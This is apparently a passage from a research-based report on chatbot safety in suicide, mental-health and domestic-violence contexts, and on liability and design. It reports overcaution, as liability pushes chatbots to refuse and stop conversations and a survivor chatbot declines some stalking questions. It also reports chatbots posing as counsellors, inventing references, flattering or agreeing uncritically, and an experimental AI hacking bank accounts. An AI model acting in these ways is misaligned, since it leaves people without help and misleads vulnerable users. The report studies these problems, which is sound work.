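Professionals miss gradual danger too. Peart and colleagues cite an analysis of domestic homicide reviews. In six cases, practitioners said they might have assessed the risk differently if they had considered earlier assessments together. Peart and colleagues also cite a study of 1,538 people who died by suicide within a year of contact with mental health services. At their last contact, 88% had been judged to be at low or no immediate risk. A chatbot that remembers earlier conversations could in principle help detect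 gradual danger, and OpenAI is attempting this with its safety summaries. But these figures are a reason not to expect any system to predict suicide reliably.

The researchers ran this test in June and July 2026. OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic have since released successors to GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 5, and the newer models may be better or worse at connecting such hints.

### Why an app and its programming interface can differ

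Peart and colleagues tested the models through a programming interface, which lets software send text to a model and receive its reply. Companies use these interfaces to build products on someone else's model. The researchers gave the models no system prompt and switched off the extra reasoning that some can do before answering. The ChatGPT and Claude apps add a system prompt, crisis banners, classifiers and sometimes memory, any of which could change what happens.

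In *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared chatbots' responses through apps and programming interfaces. In February and March 2026, they tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Llama with 30 questions related to suicide, which clinicians had sorted into five levels of risk. They sent each question to each chatbot 100 times through the app and 100 times through the programming interface, for a total of 30,000 responses.

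The study measured how often the chatbots answered directly rather than refusing, offering only general safety language, or pointing to a crisis line. The apps gave direct answers 62.2% of the time and the interfaces 77.4%. For the riskiest questions, the apps did so 4.6% of the time and the interfaces 24.8%. For questions at the next-highest risk level, the figures were 48.4% and 80.1%.

Direct answers aren't always harmful. Someone who asks how common suicide is should probably get the number, since refusing would make an app less useful but no safer. Claude and Gemini gave the most direct answers overall, but that doesn't necessarily make them the most dangerous. Direct answers to the riskiest questions are much more likely to do harm, and the interfaces gave these about five times as often.

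The results of Peart and colleagues may therefore underestimate how well the companies' own apps protect people. The results may be closer to what happens in a homework helper or companion app that another company has built on the same model without adding safeguards. Someone using such an app may not know which model it uses and cannot see which protections are missing.

The apps do better, but that does not make them safe. In this comparison they still answered almost half of the high-risk questions directly, and the erratic crisis banner in ChatGPT Health was also part of a consumer product. Newer versions have replaced many of the models that Cantor and colleagues tested, but companies can still change an app's safeguards without changing the model, so the reason for the gap remains.

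### Correct advice that puts a survivor in danger

An answer can be technically correct and still endanger someone whose partner is monitoring them, whereas in the medical tests a dangerous answer was also medically wrong. Suppose a woman finds a tracking device in her car and asks a chatbot how to get rid of it. Removing the device will stop the tracking, but the man who put it there may notice that the car has stopped moving on his map, guess that she has found the device and become violent. If she destroys it, she may also lose evidence she needs for the police or a court.

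Tabassum, Dandekar and colleagues (2026), in *When Technically Plausible Advice Is Unsafe*, looked for advice of this kind. They drew questions from ten years of posts to a Reddit community about stalking and put 50 of them to five chatbots in September 2025. Three were general-purpose: GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. The other two, HopeChat and Ruth, were built to support survivors of domestic violence.

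The researchers labelled an answer as damaging if it recommended something that could increase the danger, alert the abuser or destroy evidence, even if the rest of the answer was sound. They gave 49 of the 250 answers (19.6%) this label. Damaging advice included blocking an abuser immediately, deleting messages, or resetting a phone without first considering evidence and how the abuser might react. Claude, GPT-5 and Ruth suggested unblocking an abuser on Facebook to recover old messages, without considering what might happen once he could make contact again.

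Damaging advice also appeared in 17.3% of relevant web search results and 13.3% of relevant Reddit threads. Although Ruth is a specialised chatbot, it failed to properly consider the risk of escalation in 44% of its answers, the highest share of the five chatbots. HopeChat seemed to make fewer dangerous suggestions partly because it gave little specific advice, and it declined some questions about stalking that didn't mention domestic violence.

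The 19.6% is a rough figure. Two coders had to judge what might provoke an unknown abuser, and they agreed only moderately before discussing their differences. The researchers also used a language model to turn long posts into short questions, which may have removed details that made the danger more obvious. Real users leave out details too, as the Oxford trial showed, but some would include much more than these questions did.

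Survivors would have had little reason to doubt the advice. In 82% to 100% of their answers, the three general-purpose chatbots explained why their recommendations would help, usually more clearly than the websites or Reddit threads did. A woman who checked the steps against her phone's official support page might well find them correct. She would see the danger only if she thought about what her partner would notice, and a chatbot can't work that out for her if it hasn't asked whether he can see her phone.

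## Who is held responsible when a chatbot's answer harms

Suppose a small restaurant uses a chatbot to answer customers' questions about allergies. A woman with a severe peanut allergy asks whether the curry is safe for her, and the chatbot wrongly tells her that it is. She trusts the answer, eats the curry, and has a life-threatening reaction. People who ask who is responsible could mean any of four things.

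They may want to know who caused the harm. Courts commonly ask whether the harm would have happened without a particular act. The woman would have ordered something else if the chatbot had answered correctly, so its answer was a cause. But so were the restaurant's decision to install the chatbot, the AI company's decision to sell it and the woman's own decision to order the curry.

People are to blame only if they took less care than they should have. If the cook switched to peanut oil and nobody updated the chatbot's ingredient list, the restaurant deserves most of the blame. If the list was right and the chatbot still gave a wrong answer, blame depends largely on how well the restaurant and the AI company had tested the chatbot.

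A company may owe compensation without deserving blame. Under strict liability, the maker of a defective product must pay for the harm the product causes, even if the maker was careful.

A duty to prevent harm applies before anyone gets hurt. The restaurant might have a duty to test the chatbot on its own menu, or to make the chatbot send allergy questions to a waiter. The restaurant could neglect that duty for a year without anyone falling ill.

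### Cause and blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five experiments on how people in the UK and the United States judge cause and blame. Participants read about an AI system that hacked into bank accounts after dealing with a user, then rated each party from 0 to 100. One experiment, with about 160 people, varied who had set the goal and who had chosen to reach it by hacking.

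| Who chose what | Cause: user | Cause: AI | Blame: user | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 82.0 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| User chose the goal, AI chose the hacking | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| AI chose both | 48.0 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |

People put most of the blame on whoever chose to hack, but they blamed humans more than AIs for the same decision. When an AI asked for money and a person decided to hack the banks, the person's blame score was 93.9. When the roles were reversed, the AI's score was about 20 points lower.

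Another experiment added the company that had developed the AI. In one version, the company knew from tests that the system could attack banks and released it anyway. In the other, it never ran the tests. Participants saw the developer as a major cause in both versions. When the AI had chosen to hack, adding the developer significantly lowered the ratings of the user but hardly changed those of the AI.

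Like the user who only asked for money, the woman in the restaurant made a harmless request and the system supplied the harmful part. Based on these results, people would probably see her as a minor cause and the AI company as a larger one. But intention seemed to matter a lot to participants, and a wrong answer about peanuts looks like a mistake, while hacking a bank looks deliberate. She is also the victim, unlike the user in the experiments.

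In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had participants rank the user, the "developer or deployer" and the AI from most responsible (1) to least responsible (3) in six situations, including one in which a restaurant chatbot gives wrong allergy information. Their analysis covers 815 US adults without a background in computer science. Across all six situations, the average rank was about 1.8 for the user, 2.0 for the developer or deployer and 2.2 for the AI. These differences are small, since each party would average 2 if all three were considered equally responsible.

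The averages tell us little about the allergy case, for which the researchers give no separate result. In the other five situations, the user had done something questionable with the chatbot's output, such as copying a wrong answer into homework or deliberately spreading false news. The allergy question is also ambiguous, because "the user" could mean the customer who typed the question or the restaurant that uses the chatbot. The restaurant is arguably the deployer too, so two participants who both blamed it could have given opposite rankings.

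The study mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes people's views. Participants gave one set of rankings, read articles about AI, and then gave another set for six different situations. Articles that described AI as thinking and deciding affected the rankings no more than plainer versions of the same articles did.

People are much more willing to hold companies responsible for a suicide. DOAR (2026), a consultancy that advises trial lawyers, surveyed 1,010 US residents eligible for jury service. Two-thirds said companies should bear responsibility when their chatbots play a role in a suicide. Older people were more likely to say so, and regular AI users were less likely. The wording assumes that the chatbot contributed to the death, which the two sides in a lawsuit often dispute.

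### Where the chatbot's share of the fault goes

A chatbot has no money and cannot be a defendant, so any fault a juror would assign to it has to go to somebody else. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested where it goes by asking 199 US adults to act as jurors in two of four invented cases involving generative AI. Participants divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the person who used the AI, the company that provided it and the AI itself. The researchers then told them that the AI could not legally bear fault and asked them to divide the 100% again.

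The table applies this to the allergic reaction, with the restaurant as the user of the AI. It assumes that the woman's losses come to $100,000 and that the court simply reduces her compensation by her share of the fault.

| How the juror divides the fault | Customer | Restaurant | AI company | Chatbot | Customer's compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10% | 35% | 40% | 15% | |
| AI company takes the chatbot's share | 10% | 35% | 55% | | $90,000 |
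| All three shares grow in proportion | 12% | 41% | 47% | | $88,000 |
| Fault moves to customer and restaurant | 25% | 45% | 30% | | $75,000 |

The percentages in the table come from three participants who judged a case about a leaked manuscript. All three began with the shares in the first row, and each ended with the shares in a different one of the other three rows. Victims can lose much more than the table shows, because courts in some US states award nothing to a victim who is even slightly at fault, and courts in other states award nothing once the victim's share of the fault reaches about half.

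Of the 190 participants whose answers in both cases passed an attention check, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault in at least one case, for a total of 97 judgements. In 71 of these (73%), fault moved to the victim, the user or both once the AI was no longer an option. But this count includes people who merely scaled up everyone else's share. After adjusting for that, fault shifted towards the victim or user in 26 judgements (27% of those that could be analysed). That is about 7% of all the judgements in the study, because most participants never blamed the AI. The effect is real, but the 73% figure greatly overstates how common it is.

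The case closest to a medical one may matter more. A man with kidney problems followed a weight-loss plan that a friend had got from a chatbot, and it harmed him. In the second round, participants put an average of 64% of the fault on him. The researchers had written the case so that he deserved about half the fault and the AI company had not contributed to the harm. At least one participant blamed him for ignoring the chatbot's advice to see a doctor. The study did not test whether this advice shifted the blame, but a referral might protect a company in court even if it does not help the patient.

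Nguyen and colleagues propose that negligent AI companies and users should be jointly and severally liable. If the restaurant went bankrupt, the woman could then collect everything she was owed from the AI company, provided the company had also been careless. This would not help her if the jury had shifted fault onto her. In a third round, participants learned how their percentages would affect the payout, and few changed their findings enough to cross a legal threshold. This is some evidence against the possible objection that jurors would find fault with a rich company just to make sure the victim gets paid. However, the participants worked alone and online, while real jurors hear from lawyers and argue with one another.

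### How users read disclaimers

Companies often warn users that a chatbot can make mistakes. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, found that some users see these warnings as an attempt to deflect blame. The researchers interviewed 34 people, mostly in their twenties, about 11 scenarios in which a chatbot behaved manipulatively. When participants felt manipulated in a scenario, the researchers asked them whom they held responsible.

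One participant thought the model and the company were both responsible, but added that "the disclaimer puts the company in a grey area". Others also felt warnings blurred who was accountable. So a disclaimer may make people suspicious of a company but less sure they can hold it to account. The researchers do not report how many participants felt this way, and the scenarios concerned manipulation rather than honest mistakes.

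Whom people blamed depended strongly on what the chatbot had done. When it posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 participants blamed the company, eight the model and two the user. When it appeared to invent academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 the company. Six blamed the user for being taken in by excessive flattery. People seem to blame the company when the behaviour looks designed, and the model when it looks like a malfunction. A wrong allergy answer looks like a malfunction, but the company still decides how much to test a product before releasing it.

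### The case for user responsibility

Many of the people Purohit and Heuer interviewed about mental health chatbots considered safety their own responsibility. The best argument for their view is that adults are entitled to take risks they understand. The woman has lived with her allergy for years and knows how dangerous a mistake would be, while the AI company did not know she existed. If the chatbot displayed a clear notice that it could be wrong about ingredients and that she should check with staff, she could have asked a waiter in less than a minute.

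Holding users partly responsible also gives them a reason to check a chatbot's answers. If companies had to pay for every bad outcome, including those that users could easily have avoided, they would raise prices or withdraw useful services from everyone.

The strength of this argument depends on how useful the warning is and what alternative the user has. The woman can act on "Check allergies with staff", but a general notice that AI makes mistakes doesn't help her judge which answers to doubt. A notice to consult a professional is of little use to somebody who has to wait four months to see one.

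### The case for company responsibility

Companies usually know far more about the risk than users do. The woman sees one answer, while the AI company may have test results showing how often its model gets ingredients wrong. People in the hacking experiments seemed to recognise this. When a malicious user ordered the attack, participants blamed the user most but thought the developer was best able to foresee the harm.

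Companies also control the design, so the restaurant can protect every customer by making the chatbot pass allergy questions to staff, while the woman can protect only herself by asking a waiter. If a waiter had given her the wrong answer, his employer would normally have to pay. Nguyen and colleagues point out that applying the same rule to chatbots would stop companies from using a system's autonomy as an excuse. They also cite a California judge's 1944 argument for strict liability, which was that manufacturers can insure against injuries and spread the cost among their customers, while an injured person may face ruin.

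The case for holding the company responsible is strongest when users are vulnerable. The argument that adults are responsible for their own choices does not apply to a 15-year-old, and applies only weakly to an adult whose suicidal thoughts or delusions affect their judgement. A company with hundreds of millions of users can be certain that some of them are in this state, even if it does not know which.

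Holding companies responsible doesn't settle which company should pay. The restaurant knows its recipes and the developer knows its model, so a sensible rule would require each to prevent the failures it can detect and fix. The rule would count the woman's own carelessness only if she had ignored a specific warning that she could easily have followed. Under that rule, the two companies bear most of the responsibility for the allergic reaction.

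### The lawsuits

Courts have begun to face these questions in cases about suicide. The family of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025 for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), the family alleges that OpenAI had technology to block users who sought copyrighted material but chose not to use it in conversations about self-harm. This argument concerns OpenAI's control over the design, and a court may reject it.

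OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company cited risk factors dating from years before he used ChatGPT, and said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Even if it is right, this count does not settle the case, because a chatbot can repeatedly recommend help and still make matters worse in the rest of the conversation. A harmful reply also does not prove that the person would otherwise have lived.

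In February 2026, a San Francisco judge agreed to coordinate 12 wrongful death suits against OpenAI, including the Raine case, and paused them until the court assigned a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). The order did not decide who was at fault.

Two other suits concern Stein-Erik Soelberg, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. The executor of Adams's estate sued in state court, alleging in a complaint quoted by Courthouse News that ChatGPT accepted and built on Soelberg's delusions. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court over his suicide, alleging that OpenAI failed to warn of risks. In April 2026, a federal judge refused to pause the federal suit while the state suit went ahead (Daily Journal, *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted*, 2026). The judge did not decide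 whether ChatGPT contributed to either death. Because Soelberg is the killer in one suit and the person harmed in the other, the cases show how hard it is to separate users from victims.

People have continued to file new suits. CBS News' *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide* covers a mother who alleges that ChatGPT's design led to her daughter's death. Tech Justice Law (2026), a legal group that represents plaintiffs, announced three more suits in October, one of them over the death of a 15-year-old. In the suit most like the allergy case, the parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medication that was keeping her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. All of these claims are allegations.

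A court can order a chatbot company to help prevent future harm before deciding who is to blame. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's ChatGPT account locked until a further hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). His former girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her and would use it to plan threats. The temporary order does not establish that OpenAI did anything wrong.

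Nguyen and colleagues note that no US state has enacted a strict liability rule specifically for AI products, so families who bring such claims must rely on older product law. The European Union's new product liability rules treat software, including AI, as a product, and apply to products released from 9 December 2026. Under these rules, an injured person will not have to prove that the maker was careless, but the claim will still depend on whether the product caused the harm.

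### What New York and California require

State laws on companion chatbots, which offer friendship or emotional support, mainly create duties to prevent harm. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by a commission that advises Virginia's legislature on technology, describes New York's 2025 law as the first. The law requires operators to make "reasonable efforts" to detect and address suicidal thoughts and self-harm.

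California passed its law, SB 243, later the same year. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. If they know a user is a minor, they must also tell the user that the chatbot is not human, remind them every three hours to take a break, and keep sexually explicit material from them.

Sixteen states passed chatbot laws in the first seven months of 2026, and several used California's as a model. Such laws usually require a referral to crisis services and exempt customer service chatbots. They probably would not cover the restaurant's chatbot, even though its mistake nearly killed someone.

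JCOTS warns that the long list of exemptions may also exclude mainstream chatbots from these laws. It sees no useful policy distinction between a companion chatbot and a general-purpose one that people use for companionship, because both can do the same emotional harm. It adds that nobody is assigned to clarify phrases such as "reasonable efforts", and that the state attorneys general who enforce most of these laws are often short of staff. New York's wording could cover anything from a fixed helpline message to a careful conversation about what is stopping the person from seeking help.

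One of the bills Virginia asked the commission to study would demand much more. If a user showed signs of a mental health crisis, the operator would have to try to notify emergency services within 24 hours. It would also have to tell the attorney general within 15 days about any death or suicide attempt linked to the chatbot. The reporting rule could produce badly needed evidence. But because detectors so often raise false alarms, the notification rule would send police or an ambulance to many people who were in no danger.

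### How liability can encourage refusal

Families can more easily sue a company over what its chatbot wrote than over what it declined to write. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 people in danger contact a chatbot. If it stays in the conversation, 20 of them die, and five families can point to a reply that may have contributed. If it gives a helpline number and stops, 30 die, but only one family can point to such a reply. Refusing leads to ten more deaths but cuts the number of likely lawsuits from five to one. Families could also sue over a refusal, but they would have to show that continuing the conversation would have saved someone.

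Unclear law adds to this pressure, and the Illinois ban on AI therapy and OpenAI's legal defence may too. In the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge attack, the company also cited the number of referrals it had made. If courts gave much weight to such counts, companies would have a reason to repeat a referral whether or not anyone acted on it.

There is little direct evidence that liability has had this effect. Nepal and colleagues found that newer chatbots repeated referrals less persistently than the versions they replaced, which would be surprising if fear of lawsuits were the main influence on their design.

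A chatbot's refusal to answer isn't always bad. If a restaurant's lawyers insist that its chatbot answer every allergy question with "please ask your waiter", the customer loses a few seconds and gets a more reliable answer. Liability does harm when it leads a company to stop its chatbot from helping someone who has nowhere better to turn, such as a suicidal person at night who won't call a helpline.

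### Whether a safe harbour would help

Kaveladze and colleagues want a legal "safe harbour" to protect developers who follow guidelines for crisis conversations. Experts would first agree on what a chatbot should do, such as ask about immediate danger, offer a suitable service and help the person contact it. A company that could show it had followed these steps would be protected from some or all claims if the person died anyway. This would remove much of the incentive to refuse and give courts a clearer standard than "reasonable efforts".

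The main difficulty is that nobody yet knows which steps work. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI often disagreed, and researchers have not tested in a trial what a chatbot should do after a suicidal person declines a referral. A guideline written now would protect companies for following steps that are partly guesswork. Companies might also stop improving their chatbots once they met the guideline, especially if the easiest things to check were whether a helpline number appeared and how often.

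A broad safe harbour would also cut off a source of evidence. JCOTS notes that much of what the public knows about social media safety came from whistleblowers, journalists and lawsuits, because the companies kept their data private. If a family could not sue, it could not force a company to hand over internal test results. It would also lose its chance of compensation, however carefully the company had followed the guideline.

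A narrower version could avoid most of these problems by treating blame and compensation separately. Following the guideline could count as strong evidence that a company had been careful, and protect it from punitive damages, which courts add to compensation to punish misconduct. The protection would depend on independent audits and published data on what happened to users, and would lapse if the company had hidden a known defect. Regulators would revise the guideline every year or two as trials produced results.

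Injured people could then claim from a fund that the industry paid into, without having to prove carelessness. The United States already compensates people for certain vaccine injuries in roughly this way. This would be harder for suicides, which usually have many causes, because the fund would still have to decide which deaths a chatbot had contributed to. A claim for the allergic reaction would be much easier to decide, since the chat log would contain the woman's question and the chatbot's answer.

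## Turning users' expectations into design requirements

Before a company can meet a duty to prevent harm, someone has to turn what users expect into something the chatbot must do in a particular situation. An expectation like "keep me safe" is too vague for an engineer to build or a tester to check.

Purohit and Heuer interviewed 20 people, asked how chatbots could support them better, and sorted the answers into five design themes. On safety and risk detection, participants wanted safeguards rather than a ban, which would have cut off support they valued. One found it "very helpful" when ChatGPT told them to call their family doctor. On accessibility and structure, participants complained that long replies overwhelmed them when they were anxious. One said that a professional starts with a questionnaire, whereas ChatGPT "just goes in kind of blind". On personalisation and memory, participants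 liked a chatbot that remembered them, but one wanted to "choose what it keeps".

The other two themes concerned links to the rest of a person's care. Some participants imagined connecting the chatbot to a fitness tracker or counselling notes, and one thought ChatGPT could tell a therapist how they were feeling. But some participants had told the chatbot things they kept from their therapist, and they might stop confiding in it if it shared conversations automatically. Users would therefore need to approve what it passes on.

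### From a wish to a test

In *AI Chatbots for Mental Health Self-Management*, Yoo, Shi and colleagues (2026) offer a way to turn what users want into design requirements. They interviewed 17 people with depression while they tried Zenny, a chatbot built on GPT-4o. For each thing participants valued, the researchers named a harm that could follow and a design that might prevent it. For example, participants valued practical information, but Zenny advised one person to stay active even though fibromyalgia, which causes widespread pain, limited their movement. The researchers therefore recommend that chatbots ask about a user's circumstances before giving advice.

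To make this recommendation testable, a designer has to add a situation and a pass mark. Two independent testers should then be able to reach the same verdict. For example, the requirement might be: "When a user with low mood asks what to do, the chatbot asks about physical limits before suggesting exercise, in at least 95% of test conversations."

The pass mark determines how many tests the company needs. If a chatbot passes all of *n* independent tests, the company can be 95% confident that its true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Thirty good replies out of 30 therefore show only that it fails less than about 10% of the time. To show a failure rate below 1%, the company would need about 300 tests without a failure, and the tests would have to resemble what real users write.

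Users' expectations can't supply every requirement, because people don't ask for protection from problems they haven't noticed. Yoo and colleagues' participants, for example, rarely raised bias in the model. *Towards Trustworthy AI* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2025) sorted Reddit discussions of seven chatbots into categories from a US government standards agency and found that reliability problems were the most common. Such complaints are useful, but they leave out wrong answers that users believed. Designers also need input from clinicians, safety tests and records of past harm.

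The table turns six expectations into features and tests.

| Users expect | Design feature | Evidence so far | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty about limits | State what the chatbot cannot judge in this case and what to do instead | People at risk rated honesty above warmth, but general warnings may also put people off good advice | Show people right and wrong answers, and count how many of each they follow |
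| Risk detection | Look for danger across the whole conversation, and ask when the signs are unclear | Peart and colleagues found weaker replies when hints came one at a time | Put the same hints in one message and across many, and compare the replies |
| Memory they control | Let users see, correct and delete what the chatbot has stored | Users ask for it in interviews | Have users delete a fact, then check whether later replies still use it |
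| Privacy | Explain who can read the chat and how long the company keeps it, before asking anything sensitive | Kwesi and colleagues' participants thought therapists' privacy rules applied | Ask users who could read their chat, and count the correct answers |
| Routes to people | Offer a suitable person or service, one-tap calling and help with the first message | No trial has tested what to do after a suicidal user declines | Count how many users reach a person within a week |
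| Respectful disagreement | Keep to the facts when the user is wrong, and explain why | Most people who had used a chatbot that always agreed thought chatbots should not do this | Ask the same question with and without the user's opinion, and compare the advice |

### Warnings and privacy notices

*Privacy assurances and professional-boundary warnings in generative AI mental health chatbots* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested two short messages that a company could easily add. The researchers asked 768 college students to imagine that their university had introduced a chatbot for questions about stress, sleep and study pressure. They randomly divided the students into four groups of 192 and gave each group a different description of the chatbot.

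One group read a privacy assurance that the chatbot would collect little personal information, protect mental health data and explain how it used the data. Another read a professional-boundary warning that the chatbot could not replace diagnosis, therapy, crisis care or medical treatment, and that students should contact a professional or the emergency services if their distress was severe or urgent. A third group read both messages and a fourth read neither. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 5.

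| Measure | Neither | Privacy assurance | Warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated trust, as the students described it | 3.34 | 3.55 | 3.49 | 3.98 |
| Intention to use the chatbot for suitable problems | 3.28 | 3.66 | 3.48 | 4.00 |
| Risk of overreliance | 3.10 | 3.03 | 2.66 | 2.42 |
| Intention to seek professional help when needed | 3.34 | 3.39 | 3.77 | 3.96 |

The warning did most to reduce the risk of overreliance and increase the intention to seek help. The privacy assurance made students more willing to use the chatbot but on its own hardly changed how much they expected to over-rely on it. A company that added only the assurance might therefore attract more users without making them more careful.

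These scores are weak evidence of what people would do in a crisis. The students never used a chatbot, and the questions about calibrated trust measured whether they saw it as useful but limited, not whether they could tell a good answer from a bad one. The warning also told them to seek professional help for severe distress before they were asked whether they would, so some may have just repeated the advice. The experiment in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* suggested that warnings may also put people off good advice.

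The privacy result also shows how easily a promise can reassure people, since students felt better protected by a chatbot that did not exist. A test of a privacy notice therefore has to check whether the company does what the notice says, as well as whether users feel safe.

Zhang and colleagues recommend concrete notices that tell users what data the company collects, whether it stores conversations, who can read them and how to delete them. They also want the chatbot to repeat its boundary warning when a user mentions severe distress, self-harm or a medical decision. The repeated warning should also tell the user how to get help.

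### Following right advice and rejecting wrong advice

A better test of trust gives people both right and wrong advice. In *Trade-offs in Social-Norm Framings for Health Chatbots*, Wadhwa, Vashistha and Jain (2026) did this with 61 community health workers in rural Rajasthan, India. The workers, all women with an average of 15 years' experience, support mothers and young children, often far from a supervisor.

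The researchers made mock-ups of four WhatsApp chatbots that gave the same information in different voices. One was neutral, one described what most local health workers did, and one told stories about a fellow worker. The fourth spoke for the health department and displayed its emblem. Each worker compared the chatbots in pairs and chose the ones she preferred. She then read questions with chatbot answers, half of them wrong, and said whether she would follow the advice.

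The researchers calculated calibrated trust as follows:

Calibrated trust = share of correct advice followed − share of incorrect advice followed

On routine questions, such as when to give a vaccine, the workers followed 90.5% of the health department chatbot's correct advice and 9.1% of its incorrect advice. The difference gives a score of 81.4 percentage points, where 100 is perfect. Someone who follows all the advice or rejects all of it scores zero. A negative score means that people followed a higher share of the incorrect advice than of the correct advice.

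| Voice | Comparisons won, out of 61 | Correct advice followed | Incorrect advice followed | Calibrated trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow worker's story | 53 | 75.0% | 90.0% | −15.0 |
| What most workers do | 36 | 86.7% | 57.1% | 29.5 |
| Neutral | 22 | 81.8% | 55.6% | 26.3 |
| Health department | 11 | 90.5% | 9.1% | 81.4 |

The workers liked the storytelling chatbot best, but it protected them least. One worker accepted its false vaccine advice, which she had never heard before, because another worker had supposedly said the same. A different worker said the health department chatbot's official style made her slow down and compare the answer with what she knew. The contrast was similar on harder questions, such as what to do when a family opposes a hospital birth, where the health department chatbot scored 81.8 points and the storytelling one scored −6.2.

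The 9.1% figure is imprecise because workers appear to have followed one of only 11 wrong answers. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 41%. The workers also judged still images, with no patient waiting.

The official voice may have worked because it reminded the workers of their training. A man with chest pain has no such training to check an answer against, so official wording might make him believe a wrong one. A company also cannot honestly speak for a health department without its permission. It can cite the relevant guideline and use plain, direct language, but Wadhwa and colleagues did not test whether these would be enough on their own. They suggest a friendly voice while someone is exploring a subject and a more formal one when the person is about to act, but this also needs testing.

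A single score for calibrated trust also doesn't show whether people are rejecting correct answers or following wrong ones. Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000 answers and 950 are correct. At the rates in the table, users of the health department version would reject about 90 correct answers and follow about five wrong ones, while users of the storytelling version would reject about 240 and follow 45.

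Wadhwa and colleagues consider following wrong advice the more serious mistake, because a worker who rejects correct advice can still rely on her training and supervisors. Someone alone at night who rejects correct advice to call an ambulance may have no such help. Companies should therefore report how often users follow wrong emergency advice and how often they reject correct emergency advice, as well as the difference between the two rates.

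### Flattery, agreement and warmth

Users may notice flattery more easily than agreement. In *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, Sun and Wang (2026) had 224 US adults discuss self-driving cars with versions of GPT-4o. Some versions praised the user and others kept a neutral tone. Both kinds included versions that came to agree with the user and versions that kept presenting both sides.

Agreeing with the user made the chatbot seem less authentic when it was full of praise (3.55 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.03 when it stayed balanced), but more authentic when its tone was neutral (4.09, compared with 3.71). Trust followed the same pattern, insofar as it depended on how authentic the chatbot seemed. The differences were small and the subject was a matter of opinion, but the results suggest that a company that removes the compliments and leaves the agreement may make its chatbot more convincing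 without making it more honest.

*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire to measure how sycophantic a chatbot seems, also found that people trusted chatbots less when they seemed fawning and more when they seemed excited. But trust had almost no relationship with uncritical agreement (correlations of −0.01 and 0.02), so a company could not rely on a drop in trust scores to learn that its chatbot agrees too readily.

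Warmth can do harm without users noticing. In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), an experiment on looking up information, people agreed more with wrong answers when the chatbot was warm. Warmth did not change whether they checked the answers, and only seven participants mentioned warmth when explaining their decisions.

Training a chatbot to be warmer can also affect the content of its answers. *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) found that such training also made models more sycophantic, even though the researchers' instructions for rewriting replies in a warmer style required every fact to stay the same. A company that makes its chatbot friendlier should therefore repeat its safety tests, even if it meant to change only the tone.

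Constant agreement may also weaken a person's ties with others. According to *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), research by Cheng and colleagues found that people whose AI fully affirmed their opinions became less willing to repair their relationships but trusted the AI more. This matters because someone in a crisis may most need to call a friend they have just fallen out with.

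*New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment in which 447 people in China chatted with a warm or a formal chatbot and then read its answer to a moral dilemma. When nobody risked death, people tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they gave the formal one more credit for making deliberate choices and being accountable for them. The dilemmas were imaginary, but the result supports a modest rule that in an emergency, a chatbot should give the instruction first. It can still be kind, but one kind sentence is enough.

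### Which safeguards researchers have evaluated

Many safeguards appear in guidelines without good evidence that they work. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* (Olisaeloka, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 21 studies, published up to July 2025, of chatbots built for mental health. Twelve of the chatbots used models that developers had trained further on selected material, such as counselling transcripts, and nine relied at least partly on carefully written instructions to the model. Developers had paid less attention to safety during use. Most studies reported no human monitoring, and crisis procedures were mostly underdeveloped.

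Only two of the 21 studies formally monitored harm, and none defined what counted as a harmful event for a chatbot. In one, clinicians supervised every reply from a chatbot called Therabot and had to step in 13 times, for instance after it gave inappropriate medical advice. The other tested a version of the therapy app Woebot, whose developers had tried it beforehand with up to 42 imaginary users and found no violations of their rules. In the trial, they recorded four undesirable replies, including one that endorsed being hungover, but no serious harm.

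Most individual safeguards have not been tested directly. Olisaeloka and colleagues conclude that chatbots with several layers of protection did better than simpler ones, but they compared different chatbots in different studies. Layered protection is still sensible, since one safeguard may catch what another misses. A partial exception to the lack of testing is the chatbot Limbic Care, which clinicians rated higher with its extra software layer than without it, but they rated its overall performance and its relationship with the user, not whether it prevented harm. Five studies also excluded people with suicidal thoughts, which protected the participants but meant the safeguards were not tested with the people who most need them.

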